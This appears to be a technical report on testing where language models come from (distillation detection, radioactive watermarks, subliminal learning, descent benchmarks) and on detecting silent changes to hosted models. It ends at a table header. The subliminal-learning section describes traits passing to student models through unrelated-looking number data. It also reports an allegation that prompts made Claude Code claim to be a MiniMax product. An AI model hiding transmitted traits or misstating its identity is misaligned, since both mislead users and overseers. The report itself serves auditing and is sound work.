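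As further evidence about R1, they used o1's habit of producing unusual Unicode characters. They replaced these characters in o1's text with plain character codes and measured how much each model's advantage over its reference on that text shrank. The drop was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students known to have learned from o1, and at most 0.037 for models presumed not to have. R1's drop was 0.937, more than ten times that of any known student, so something other than distillation may contribute, such as the large difference between R1 and its reference.

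### Patterns of grammar

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a test that is more widely usable because it needs only text. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, so "The answer is correct" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adjective. It then counts sequences of three to five consecutive labels in the replies of the suspect and of each candidate, and computes the distance between the suspect's counts and each candidate's average counts.

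Some candidates' writing resembles that of all the others, so SCOUT compares the suspect's distance from each candidate with the other candidates' distances from that candidate. Suppose a suspect is 0.30 from A and 0.35 from B. If the other candidates are typically 0.30 from A and 0.50 from B, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the suspect is no closer to A than usual but three standard deviations closer to B, so SCOUT selects B.

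Jang and colleagues tested both methods on twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two R1 distillations. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1.

| Questions | Rawat and colleagues, original base as reference | Rawat and colleagues, R1 distillation as reference | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first set | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Mathematics, second set | 12 | 3 | 12 |
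| Conversation, first set | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Conversation, second set | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The reference method fails when the reference has already learned from the teacher, because the comparison then shows only what changed afterwards. It also did badly on conversation, even though the examiner had the right reference. SCOUT's perfect score is limited evidence that it works more generally, since all twelve models come from two parents. SCOUT also had to pick one of ten candidates each time, so it would have picked a teacher even for a model that had none.

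In a separate experiment, SCOUT had the option to return no match. It identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and made no false attributions when the true teacher was not among the candidates. But accuracy fell sharply when the candidates included models closely related to the teacher, and further fine-tuning could hide the teacher completely. Jang and colleagues warn that a match is not conclusive evidence that a model's outputs were used for training, and that the lack of a match does not rule it out.

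A student's base model seems to affect its writing style less than one might expect. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) presents a classifier that assigns texts to model families. The classifier assigned two students of a GPT model to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

A company can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, determines the random numbers used to choose among plausible next tokens. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but someone with the key can detect it. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark radioactive if a student model trained on the text inherits a detectable bias towards the same choices. In its experiments, three kinds of watermark passed from a teacher model's worked solutions to a student.

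Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Meta, developed a test in *Watermark Basins* that needs only the suspect's replies:

1. The owner generates new text from the teacher with the real key, and again with many decoy keys that it has never used in its service.
2. A small separate model converts each set of texts, including the suspect's, into a gradient, the change in that model's weights that would make the texts more likely.
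3. The owner removes the parts of the gradients that are common among models trained without a watermark, since they mostly reflect the subject and format of the answers.
4. The owner ranks the keys by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the suspect's.

If the suspect model never trained on text generated with the real key, that key is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first against 999 decoys. The test therefore has an exact false positive rate, by the same argument as the permutation test, with decoy keys in place of renumbered models.

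Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from one watermarked teacher model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier test that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning did not prevent detection. Further training on text without the watermark could weaken the signal in the students' replies, but the signal remained easy to find in their weights.

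Anthropic has watermarked the text of its newly released Claude models since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that the system is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, one of the three watermarks that passed to student models in *TextSeal*. The watermark cannot help detect training on text collected from earlier Claude models. A match would not prove that a developer queried Claude, because users publish Claude's text on the web, where other companies may gather it as training data. Anyone relying on the test would need to know how much of this text is enough to produce a match.

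*How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a different signature. Its authors trained a teacher to shift the probabilities of 256 chosen tokens whenever certain neurons were active. They detected the signature in a student trained on the teacher's probabilities, but did not detect it in a student trained only on text, which is how most outsiders would have to train one. The p-values for the text-trained student were 0.012 and 0.035, above the threshold they had set for detection.

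### Subliminal learning

Students can also acquire a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although it never saw the instruction.

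Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher's number sequences could pick up the teacher's preferences, but mostly only when the two shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if both start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. This suggests a way to test whether a suspect model shares an origin with an open base model. An examiner could give the base model an unusual preference, fine-tune the suspect on number sequences from the altered model, and check whether the suspect picks up the preference.

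Several later results support the idea. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters passed between copies of one Qwen model through answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026) reports weak transfer between model families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few per cent. Before training, the Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers.

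Tang and colleagues separated the properties that two copies of a model share. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

| Family | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase |
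|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | initialization, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | data order, not initialization | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | initialization, not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | training data, not initialization | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

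Transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model. But sharing only the initialization made no clear difference in OLMo, and in one case the probability rose by 61 points between Pythia models with different initializations and data orders. A positive result therefore does not prove shared origin. An examiner would have to run the same experiment on models known to be unrelated to see how much transfer occurs without a shared origin.

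A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, even when teacher and student were the same model. One Qwen student expressed a preference for wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the 9% before training. Nief and colleagues also report that the effect disappears when training updates all the weights, though Tang and colleagues observed it in that case.

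An examiner who has the suspect's weights would do better to compare them directly. The experiment might be useful for closed models that customers can fine-tune, such as the OpenAI models on which Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling its models on 23 February 2026. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

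The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale and to how the companies obtained access. The agencies say the companies used proxy services that evade regional restrictions and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. Among other things, they allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. They also say that MiniMax used prompts to tell Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

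China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called them unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, as reported in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry said the accusations had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral and common practice that the United States is politicising to protect its dominance, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It had made a similar claim in July, reported in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Cursor's Composer 2 would not be an example of such distillation, since Cursor started from Kimi's weights and had permission.

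The two governments are partly arguing about different things. When China defends distillation as a normal practice, it does not answer the charge that companies evaded access restrictions, and its general denial does not address the particular accounts or models. The American case relies on information that outsiders cannot check. Rawat and colleagues note that AI companies detect distillation mainly from request metadata, linked IP addresses and similar signs. From such records alone, a company can show that a group of accounts collected replies on a large scale, but not which model was trained on those replies, so the agencies' claims about particular models must rest on further evidence or inference.

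Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first release of R1. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Tests on the models have not yet corroborated the agencies' specific claims. The main published hint about R1 points to o1, which is not on the advisory's list for DeepSeek. Better tests could establish that a model learned from Claude's or GPT's text, but not whether its developer broke the terms of service to get it. The developer might have used a public dataset, or trained on the outputs of another model that had learned from Claude.

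## How often the descent tests are right

Most of the error rates given so far come from each test's developers, who chose the models they tested. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead ran eight methods on one benchmark, which they call LeaFBench. It covers models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from seven families, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

The benchmark contains 149 model instances in 13 categories. Of these, 65 are separate sets of weights: base models, instruction-tuned models (fine-tuned to follow instructions), other fine-tunes, models with adapters, quantized copies, merges, and models trained further on a teacher model's outputs. The other 84 are the same seven instruction-tuned models run with different system prompts, sampling settings or added documents. Shao and colleagues compared 13 source models with all 149 instances, which gives 1,937 pairs.

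The last column of the table gives the share of related pairs that each method detects at the threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs as related.

| Method | What it examines | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Standard-deviation curve | weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradients | gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
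| TRAP | replies | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | replies | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Average reply embedding | replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

HuRef and the standard-deviation curve, the two methods that use the models' weights, both ranked every related model above every unrelated one for 12 of the 13 source models. The exception was TinyLlama, the smallest model, for which HuRef had an AUC of 0.94 and the standard-deviation curve had an AUC of 0.88.

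These results do not rule out the objection raised in the Pangu dispute, that separately trained models can have similar curves if their developers used the same design and training recipe. LeaFBench has only one pair of base models from the same series, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Its unrelated pairs all come from seven model families, which form only 21 pairs of families, so a threshold that gives 1% false positives on LeaFBench may give a different rate on other models.

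REEF had an AUC of 0.99 for both instruction tuning and adapters, but only about 0.85 for other fine-tunes, quantized copies and models trained on a teacher's outputs. Its AUC also varied by model family, from 1.00 for Mistral to 0.75 for Llama 2. Among the types of derivation, the gradient method had its lowest AUCs for fine-tuning (0.73) and quantization (0.75). With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its AUC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

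The four methods that compare replies did worst when the weights had changed. Their AUCs were 0.51 to 0.62 for fine-tuned models and 0.51 to 0.66 for models with adapters, compared with 0.59 to 0.76 when only the system prompt or the sampling settings differed.

The overall detection rates overstate how well these methods find derived models. Going by the published list of models, about 35% of the related pairs are a source model and an exact copy of its weights, often with a different system prompt. Model Equality Testing detected 35.6% of related pairs, about the same as a test that recognised only exact copies would. Its AUC on fine-tuned models and models with adapters was 0.51.

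Overall accuracy is even less informative. Only about 14% of the pairs are related, so always answering "unrelated" would give the correct answer about 86% of the time, compared with 84% for LLMmap.

### Query methods with other purposes

Three of the four query methods have a different purpose from the one LeaFBench measures. LLMmap and TRAP identify which known model an application is using. Model Equality Testing checks whether an endpoint serves a particular model, so it is correct when it finds that a fine-tuned copy differs from the original, but LeaFBench counts that result as a miss. The fourth method, which averages numerical representations of the replies, is a simple baseline that Shao and colleagues made for comparison. They also shortened TRAP's search for a suffix from 1,500 steps to 100, which they considered enough.

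Methods designed to detect descent do somewhat better. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of a coding question and measures how this changes a model's replies. If one model derives from another, the same misspellings should change their replies in similar ways. With 200 replies per model, the method had an AUC of 0.776 on LeaFBench and detected 40.3% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. ZeroPrint, an earlier method that also alters the questions, had an AUC of 0.72 and detected 32 to 37%.

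Han and colleagues also ran the method from *LLM DNA*, which had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in that paper's experiments. On LeaFBench, its AUC was 0.81 and it detected 29% of related pairs. Some of the drop may come from the different mix of models and settings, but it shows that a method's score on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

### The agreement-rate tester under other conditions

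The eight methods did not include the tester that Nikolić and colleagues built. Its reported precision of 90 to 95% and recall of 80 to 90% seem to conflict with the poor results of the other query methods. Two differences probably explain much of the gap.

One is the measure, because precision depends on how many of the suspects are derived models. In Bench-B, the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 suspects were. With 2,000 prompts, the tester named about 295 parents correctly (a recall of 77%) and about 26 wrongly (a precision of 92%). It falsely matched 17% of the 148 models with no known relatives if all 26 errors concerned those models, and none of them if the errors were all derived models matched to the wrong parent. A tester can therefore have high precision in such a collection and still have a false positive rate well above 1%.

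The other difference is the format of the prompts. *Stemma* tested the agreement-rate method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. When each model received prompts in its recommended format, the base models got plain text, while most of the others got the same text inside a chat template, which adds markers and sometimes a system message. In this setup, the method had an AUC of 0.556 and detected 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. When every model received plain text, its AUC was 0.988.

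The agreement rate can therefore be a good measure of descent if the examiner controls exactly what the models read. Someone who can download the weights has that control, but a customer of a chat service usually doesn't. The mismatch hurt the tester's performance most when the source was a base model, with an AUC of 0.46, compared with 0.72 when the source was instruction-tuned and also used a chat template.

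Results on LeaFBench follow a similar pattern. TRAP's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.71 when the source was a base model, and between 0.78 and 0.89 when it was instruction-tuned. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give less predictable replies. Differences in prompt format may also have contributed to the gap.

*Stemma*'s own method reduces the problem by asking multiple-choice questions and recording only which option the suspect picks. It asks each question several times, with the options in a different order each time. In one example, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched that base on 10. Across the 770 pairs, the method had an AUC of 0.967 and a detection rate of 87.8% at 1% false positives.

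This is far better than any query method has done on LeaFBench, and the method stayed accurate when the suspect models had different system prompts or sampling settings. But the benchmark comes from the method's developers and covers only seven model families. The result would be more convincing if someone else had chosen the models.

### When few of the suspects are copies

A detection rate and a false positive rate do not by themselves show how likely it is that a positive result is correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of suspects that really are derived from the model in question. If the base rate is π, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, the probability that a positive result is correct is

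dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

A test with Model Equality Testing's detection rate of 35.6% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1,780 of 5,000 derived models and 50 of 5,000 unrelated ones, so 97% of its positive results would be correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 models were derived, it would flag about 36 of those and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated ones, and only 26% of its positive results would be correct.

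The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for the standard-deviation curve, again with 1% false positives.

| Share of suspects that are derived | Correct positives, Model Equality Testing | Correct positives, standard-deviation curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 26% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% |

The first row might fit a dispute where other evidence already exists, such as the identifier that a developer found in Cursor's network traffic. The last two rows are closer to a search through a whole repository for copies of one base model. In such a search, half or more of the matches would be false, even if the test missed almost no real copies.

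Only a lower false positive rate solves this problem. The standard-deviation method's false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1,900 for 95% of its matches to be correct when one suspect in 100 is derived. Confirming that rate by experiment would require testing about 5,700 independent pairs of unrelated models without a false positive. The order test doesn't need such an experiment because its false positive rate follows from a proof.

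A negative result is also stronger evidence against descent from some tests than from others. If half the suspects are derived, a negative result from Model Equality Testing reduces the probability of descent from 50% to 39%, while one from the standard-deviation curve reduces it to less than 1%. Deliberately disguising a derived model can lower any of these detection rates, which makes a negative result weaker evidence against descent.

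### Benchmarks without a false match

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs. It identified the right parent for all 13 and made no false matches at its reporting threshold of 0.90. But a test with a 2.8% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 107 independent pairs (0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05). Similarly, a test that finds the right parent only 79% of the time would have about a 5% chance of finding all 13.

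If the false positive rate were 2.8% and errors were independent, an unrelated model compared with 37 bases would have a 65% chance of matching at least one. The true rate may well be much lower, since no unrelated pair scored above 0.66. But the same few models recur throughout the 107 pairs, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would. Bin Adil and Aamir say that the result means "no errors at this scale" and plan to expand the benchmark to 300 pairs. Even 300 unrelated pairs without an error would not rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

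They also left two derived models out of the main score because modelDNA was not expected to classify them. One was a quantized copy in a format the tool could not fully read, and the other was SOLAR-10.7B, the expanded version of Mistral 7B. modelDNA reported no match for SOLAR and noted that the number of layers differed.

Cisco has published a similar tool called the Model Provenance Kit. In Cisco's own test on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, the tool misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one half as wide, so the tool probably missed real relationships rather than reporting false ones. Even if it reported no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs, its false positive rate could still be 5%. Cisco counts distillation as descent, but by the definition used here, "unrelated" would be the correct result if the 4-layer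 model started with none of its teacher's weights.

The test set did include some difficult unrelated pairs, such as Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which share an architecture. Cisco's tool measures how similar two models' tokenizers are but leaves this out of the score, because unrelated developers often use the same tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia, for example, share one and would look related if the score included it.

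Xu and Sheng found that HuRef and REEF both identified the correct base for all 48 derived models in their comparison, but the task was easier because the right family was always among the six candidates. On LeaFBench, where REEF had to separate related from unrelated pairs with a single threshold, it detected only 63% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

### Nemotron and Qwen

Weight methods and behavioural methods can also disagree because they respond to different kinds of influence. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares one method of each kind on Nemotron, Nvidia's model family. According to public documentation, some Nemotron models start from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights, and others from weights Nvidia trained itself.

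The weight method was Cisco's Model Provenance Kit. The behavioural method, from the company VAIL, runs each model on fixed inputs and makes a fingerprint from its output scores, which requires more than the text of a reply. Employees of Cisco and VAIL wrote the study, so each company was assessing its own product.

For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue, taking the closest 15 of 184 for Cisco's method and the closest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's. The table shows the average share of these neighbours that belonged to the Qwen family.

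| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Cisco's weight method | VAIL's behavioural method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Share of Qwen in the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods ranked the three groups in the order the documentation would suggest. Randomly reshuffling the models among the groups almost never produced an ordering this clear (p = 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's). Many of the models are versions of one another, though, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest.

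The methods' results differ most on the models that Nvidia trained from scratch. Their weights are no closer to Qwen's than the catalogue average, but their behaviour is closer. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave more like Qwen without giving them any of Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but cannot separate its effect from that of differences between the two catalogues and fingerprints.

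The study gives no error rate for individual models, and its averages don't show how much the groups overlap. With Cisco's method, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among models with Qwen weights and among those with Nvidia's own, so an examiner could not use it to decide which group a particular model belongs to. A direct comparison with the suspected base would be a better test.

### Reporting a match

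A report of a match should show the score next to the scores of comparable unrelated models. These models should include some with the same design as the suspected parent or from the same series, if any exist. The report should also give the number of separately trained families that the comparison models represent. modelDNA prints the distribution of unrelated models' scores beside every score, partly because of the Pangu dispute.

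The report also needs to list every candidate the examiner tried, because a false match is more likely when there are many candidates or the real parent is not among them. Even when the parent is on the list, close relatives can be impossible to tell apart. For example, a fine-tune of Mistral 7B may match both version 0.1 and version 0.3, and modelDNA reports a tie if the two probabilities are within 0.03.

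Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula behind these probabilities to artificial examples, and they consider the rankings and verdicts more reliable than the exact values. Their tool describes a match as "statistically consistent with derivation", wording that allows for other explanations. It reports an inconsistency only if the weights contradict an uploader's explicit claim about the model's origin, because leaving the parent field blank is not a false statement. Anyone can repeat the comparison with the same version of the database.

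Other evidence should support the score before anyone acts on it. *Stemma* warns against using its result as the sole basis for attributing a model or enforcing a licence. Chang and colleagues do not accept statistical similarity alone as proof of descent, even when it comes from the weights. They require official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the model files, or an authoritative analysis by a third party.

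Finally, the examiner must be able to withhold a verdict. Besides its "suggestive" band, modelDNA has a category for insufficient evidence. That category would have suited SOLAR better than "no match", because the tool could not line up the two models' layers and so had not really compared them.

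## Detecting that a served model has changed

A customer can check whether a hosted model is still the one tested earlier by comparing the endpoint's replies with its earlier replies, or with those of a reference copy run from published weights. Tests of descent don't work for this because they don't detect small changes such as quantization.

### What can change behind a fixed name

A provider can change a served model by fine-tuning or quantizing the weights, editing the system prompt, or adding a filter that blocks some requests. It can alter sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. It can also update the inference software, move to different processors, or send some requests to a different version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider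 does not disclose it.

Providers intentionally change which model some names refer to. An alias such as "gpt-5" points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each alias points to.

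Even when a model's name includes a date, users have to trust the provider not to change the model behind it. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one described in its published safety evaluation. Replicate, a hosting company, comes closest to solving this by labeling each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents, and keeping old versions available under their hashes. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

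Several companies may offer the same open-weight model under the same name but with different settings. Of seven hosts, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it ran each model. It served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Testing these services may also breach a contract, because six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses broadly enough that benchmarking might count as one.

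### Changes that providers have reported

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's replies. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 5 August one bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

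Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The last bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, and it sometimes made the system drop the most probable token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can easily miss them.

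Anthropic described a different kind of failure in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, to reduce delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. None of them affected the programming interface (API) through which other developers call the models, so a monitor connected to the API would not have detected them. Checking a product therefore requires sending the test questions through that product.

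Complaints of deterioration sometimes have several small causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when the Codex team investigated such complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, it found only a combination of smaller issues and shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. Other cases had a simple cause. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's model Grok ran with a modified system prompt for users on the platform X. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025).

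### Why identical calls give different numbers

A model's log-probabilities for a fixed prompt vary even when nobody has changed the model, so a difference from stored values doesn't by itself show that the model has changed. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probability of each possible next token fluctuated around its average.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 both times, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

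Running the same calculation on the same hardware usually gives the same result every time, but users still see differences. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. A server processes many people's requests in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the service is, which a user can neither see nor control. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics processors can also alter replies significantly, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of the chain of thought.

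Even a model's text can vary at temperature 0, although the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

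A customer can't make a provider run such software, so a usable test has to check whether two sets of replies differ by more than the ordinary variation within each set.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to detect changes using only the model's text output. The examiner sends the same prompts to an endpoint and to a reference, which can be a local copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date, and tests the null hypothesis that both produce replies with the same probabilities.

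The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions. It depends on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two replies are. If y and y′ are two replies from the reference and z and z′ are two replies from the endpoint, all to the same prompt, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E stands for the average over replies and prompts. If the two sources are the same, a reply from one should resemble replies from the other as much as it resembles those from its own source, and the MMD should be close to zero.

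The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the reference gives "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint gives "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two replies from each source match in two positions. Of the four pairs with one reply from each source, two match in one position and two in none, for an average of 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. To get a p-value, the examiner can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and count how often the MMD is at least this large.

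This kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss some differences completely. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability and another answers "red bus" or "blue car", also with equal probability, the true MMD is zero. Other kernels can detect these differences, but they did worse with small samples. For example, a test that counts identical replies finds few matches when replies are long, because long replies almost never repeat.

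Gao and colleagues tested the method on five Mistral and Llama models, using 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages as prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the models were fine-tuned on computer code and tested with Wikipedia prompts.

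An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged only endpoints that differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, because serving models at 16 bits is commonly accepted.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
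| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Anyscale | 13 | 0 |

These results describe the services only as they were in 2024. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and state that they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

A flagged endpoint may still have been serving the original weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were less varied than the original's, which a change in sampling settings could explain. Distance is also only a rough guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much two endpoints' accuracy differed.

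Each test of an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. That is cheap for an occasional audit, but not for checking hundreds of endpoints every hour.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can reveal a change with far fewer calls. Suppose a change moves a token's log-probability from −0.70 to −0.72, and individual readings have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 50 independent calls to each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/50) = 0.004. The shift of 0.02 is five times as large, so z = 5.

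Now suppose the service returns only the sampled token. The token's probability has fallen from 0.4966 to 0.4868, a difference of 0.0098. Each reply shows only whether the token appeared, and with n replies per version the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). Reaching z = 5 takes about 130,000 replies per version, or 2,600 times as many calls.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. After N calls in each period, it computes

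S = (1/n) Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared in any of the lists. Services return only a short list, usually 5 to 20 tokens. If a token is missing from one reply, the method gives it the lowest value on that reply's list, because its true value cannot be higher. A permutation test then shuffles the calls between the periods to give a p-value.

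The prompt works even though it is unrelated to the change the examiner is looking for, because fine-tuning or quantization typically changes all the weights, and therefore the probabilities after almost any prompt. Prompts of about 33 tokens raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Each version is made by fine-tuning the full model or training an adapter for 1 to 512 steps, removing between 1/1,024 and all of the weights, or adding random noise of varying strength. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the usual variation. The next table compares the method with Model Equality Testing and with scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

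| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
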